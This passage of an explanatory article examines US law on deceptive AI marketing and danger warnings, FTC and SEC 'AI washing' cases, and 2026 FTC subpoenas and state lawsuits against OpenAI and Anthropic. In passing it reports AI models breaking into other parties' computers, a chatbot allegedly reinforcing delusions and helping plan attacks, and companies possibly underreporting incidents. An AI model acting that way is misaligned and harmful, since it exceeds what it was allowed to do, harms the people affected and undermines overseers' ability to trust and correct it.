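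The FTC could still enforce some of the promises. It has long treated a broken public promise, such as one in a privacy policy, as deception. If a company told customers that an independent auditor checks its models under the accord, and no auditor did, the agency could bring a case without a new law. A vague promise, such as one to monitor alignment, would be harder to enforce.

The accord's title is also confusing, because on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In official usage, the phrase now covers even simple AI, such as a program that sorts mail. In the bill by Sanders and Casar, it refers to something that would be dangerous enough to outlaw. LaCroix and colleagues describe how companies benefit from terms that have both a grand and a modest meaning, and Trump's order has created such a term.

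### What makes a claim deceptive

American law restricts hype only when it is deceptive. The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. An omission can also be deceptive. When a company aims a product at a particular group, such as children, the agency considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim.

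The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, so an executive who honestly believes a false claim can still break the law by making it. Sincerity hardly matters under this test, though it is the main issue in the public argument about AI warnings.

A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. Suppose a firm announces, without having tested it, that its chatbot reads X-rays as accurately as a radiologist, and a later study finds that it does. The firm has still broken the rule, and by that standard its claim was hype, because it had no evidence at the time.

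How the law treats a claim depends on how specific it is:

| Kind of statement | Example | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Vague praise | "Our most capable model yet" | Lawful as puffery, if reasonable buyers wouldn't rely on it |
| Specific fact | "98 percent accurate" | Deceptive if it is false, or if the company lacked good evidence for it |
| Forecast | "The next version will halve your costs" | Lawful if the company had a reasonable basis, even if the forecast fails |
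| Opinion | "We believe our safeguards are adequate" | Lawful if the speaker believes it and doesn't hide facts that undermine it |

Courts make a similar distinction when shareholders sue. In a 2023 case against Upstart, a company that uses AI to assess borrowers, a federal court in Ohio found that calling the company's model "a fairly magical thing" was puffery. It let the suit proceed on more specific statements about the model's advantages over traditional credit scores.

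Securities law gives companies more leeway on forecasts. A 1995 statute protects public companies from shareholder suits over forecasts that prove wrong, if they include meaningful cautions. But the protection doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so Anthropic had to be more careful in its prospectus than an established company has to be in a quarterly report. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about how it reached the opinion. For example, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful implies that it has made some effort to find out.

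Most danger warnings are difficult to challenge under these rules. A court would probably not find Evan Hubinger's estimate that the risk of extinction is above 10% material to consumers, because people don't buy subscriptions on the basis of it. The First Amendment to the US Constitution also protects an essay about public policy more strongly than an advertisement. A warning would be easiest to challenge if it were also a claim about a product. For example, if a company said its model was too dangerous to release because it had found thousands of serious flaws, and the flaws didn't exist, customers who paid for access could fairly say the company had misled them. California's SB 53 goes further for large developers because it bans false statements about catastrophic risk whether or not anyone buys anything.

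### Cases against AI washing

The first American penalties for AI washing went to two little-known investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the financial markets, settled cases against them in March 2024. Delphia had claimed that its AI used clients' data to choose investments, but the SEC found that it could not do this. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and could not support the claim. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

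Delphia's case gives some reason to doubt that scrutiny quickly makes companies' claims accurate. In 2021, the firm admitted to SEC examiners that it hadn't used clients' data in the way it claimed. It corrected some statements but kept making similar ones until 2023.

The FTC followed in September 2024 with Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases. One was against DoNotPay, which sold "the world's first robot lawyer" and, according to the agency, had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. Three concerned schemes that promised customers income from AI-powered online shops. The fifth was against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake product reviews.

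Ferguson dissented in the Rytr case when he was one of the five commissioners, and in December 2025, under his leadership, the agency cancelled its order against the company. The agency was retreating from punishing a toolmaker for what its customers might do, but not from punishing false claims. In April 2025 the FTC had acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general text, which is little better than chance if half the samples were human-written.

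The same month, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. He had told them that AI completed purchases for the app's users. According to the prosecutors, the AI completed practically none, and contractors in the Philippines did the work by hand.

None of these cases involved a leading AI laboratory, a forecast or a danger warning. Regulators pursued plainly false claims about what a product could already do, which are the easiest to disprove. Nobody had tested the laboratories' claims in the same way, so the cases don't show that those claims are accurate. The penalties were also small. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, though it can seek heavy penalties if the company later breaks an order.

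### The FTC's inquiry

On September 30, 2026, the day after the accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the dangers their products might pose to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the investigation had begun that summer.

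On October 14 the FTC sent each company a civil subpoena of more than 50 pages. It asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Investigators can use these to compare what a company told customers with what its engineers told each other. OpenAI replied that it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

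On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the same day the company was presenting its share offering to investors. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, wrote that the focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm a warning in its prospectus that it would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny. The evidence that the scrutiny is disproportionate is thin, because OpenAI had received the same kind of subpoena, and the agency said that people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify, without naming them.

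Ferguson accuses the companies of panicking the public about AI, and he is also investigating them because their AI may be dangerous. He can consistently do both. He can doubt that a company is sincere about extinction and still believe that its models broke into other people's computers, since the companies have admitted the break-ins. He has also said that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems. His agency is acting on the companies' admissions while he disputes their larger warnings, much as Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's theory of persuasion would predict.

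Deception may be the wrong charge for the break-ins themselves, because Hugging Face was not a customer misled by an OpenAI advertisement. The FTC can also act against *unfair* practices, which cause consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A public interest law group made a similar argument when it sued OpenAI over the break-in on September 29, claiming that the company was knowingly engaging in an unfair business practice.

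The inquiry may end without a case, and a subpoena is not an accusation. If the inquiry goes ahead, it could produce the best evidence yet about whether executives believe their own warnings, because witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution. Basu noted that on the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the first break-ins. Investigators could find out who received those warnings and what the company was telling the public at the time. The public might never see the answers, though, because the FTC generally must keep such material confidential unless it uses it in a case.

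### Eight states against OpenAI

On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. Brenna Bird, Iowa's attorney general, said that "OpenAI is hurting kids and they are lying to Iowans" by claiming the product is safe.

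OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, but that no system could be perfect. It cited its parental controls and break reminders, and said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) also reported that the company promised to keep improving the protections.

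In these suits, the states accuse OpenAI of playing down a danger to its users, whereas the usual complaint is that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their technology. Consumer law covers the states' complaint more easily because a parent who believes a chatbot is safe may let a child use it, which makes the claim of safety material.

The dispute will probably depend on what OpenAI promised. "Industry-leading" on its own is close to puffery. A statement that ChatGPT blocks instructions for self-harm would be specific enough for a court to compare with records of conversations. An unqualified claim that a product is "safe" falls between the two. OpenAI can argue that nobody takes it to mean perfectly safe, and the states can reply that parents take it to mean at least that the chatbot won't coach a child towards suicide. No court has yet decided which reading is right, and the allegations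 remain unproven.

The states may also quote Altman's warnings about AI to show that OpenAI knew its technology was dangerous. His remarks about extinction would be weak evidence of this, because a person can fear a future superintelligence and still think today's chatbots are harmless. A memo about distressed users would be far more relevant.

The states could win much more money than the FTC has won from AI firms. A similar strategy won $942 million from Meta, but 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against that company, compared with eight in these suits. Seven of the eight are Republicans, and their suits show that Republican officials who are suspicious of AI companies aren't always indifferent to the risks. They were asking courts to police the companies when a Republican White House was relying on self-policing.

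### More accurate or merely quieter

Liability could improve safety statements by making companies check their facts, or it could lead them to say less. No study seems to have measured either effect on AI companies, but research on what companies tell investors suggests both happen.

The 1995 protection for forecasts reduced the legal risk of making them. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) found that technology and drug companies then issued more forecasts, especially companies at greater risk of a lawsuit. This suggests that fear of liability had discouraged them from making forecasts. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) found that companies told investors less after shareholders sued them over their disclosures.

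In *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, Skinner (1994) found that companies were more likely to volunteer early news of poor earnings than of good earnings, and argued that they did so partly to avoid being sued for hiding a problem. Although penalties for wrong forecasts reduce the number of forecasts, penalties for concealment lead companies to disclose bad news, as they did with Anthropic's very long list of risk factors.

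Some companies have made their claims more precise after being challenged. In 2025, the National Advertising Division, a body through which American advertisers regulate themselves, reviewed Microsoft's claim that its AI assistant, Copilot, made workers more productive. It found that the supporting study had measured whether people *felt* more productive, and recommended that Microsoft say so or drop the claim. That correction left buyers better informed than silence would have. It was possible because the claim contained a number that someone could trace to a study. A company worried about liability can avoid such trouble by using vaguer words. Under the deception test, "transforms your work" is safer than "saves 30 minutes a day", although the second is far more useful to a buyer.

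Legal pressure on AI companies in 2026 gives them a reason to disclose less about their failures. OpenAI and Anthropic described several break-ins by their models in detail, and lawyers and officials then used the incidents against them. Walker noted that in late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential security incidents, some of which the public had not heard about. Florida's attorney general cited a news report about the investigations when he asked a court to restrict OpenAI. A company lawyer who saw that request might reasonably advise the company to publish less.

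Liability may also have made OpenAI more cautious about what it releases. On September 28, it halted the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did poorly in safety tests. The FTC's inquiry was already under way, and Florida had sued in June. Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI was worried about the model and how much about the courts.

Governments can reduce companies' incentive to stay silent about incidents by requiring them by law to report them. In October, the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal body that Ferguson co-chairs, announced that all AI companies must immediately report incidents and fix them. Curi reported that the announcement followed what the administration called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. Under such a rule, each company still initially decides what counts as an incident. A company with tens of thousands of possible cases could avoid reporting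 most of them by defining the term narrowly.
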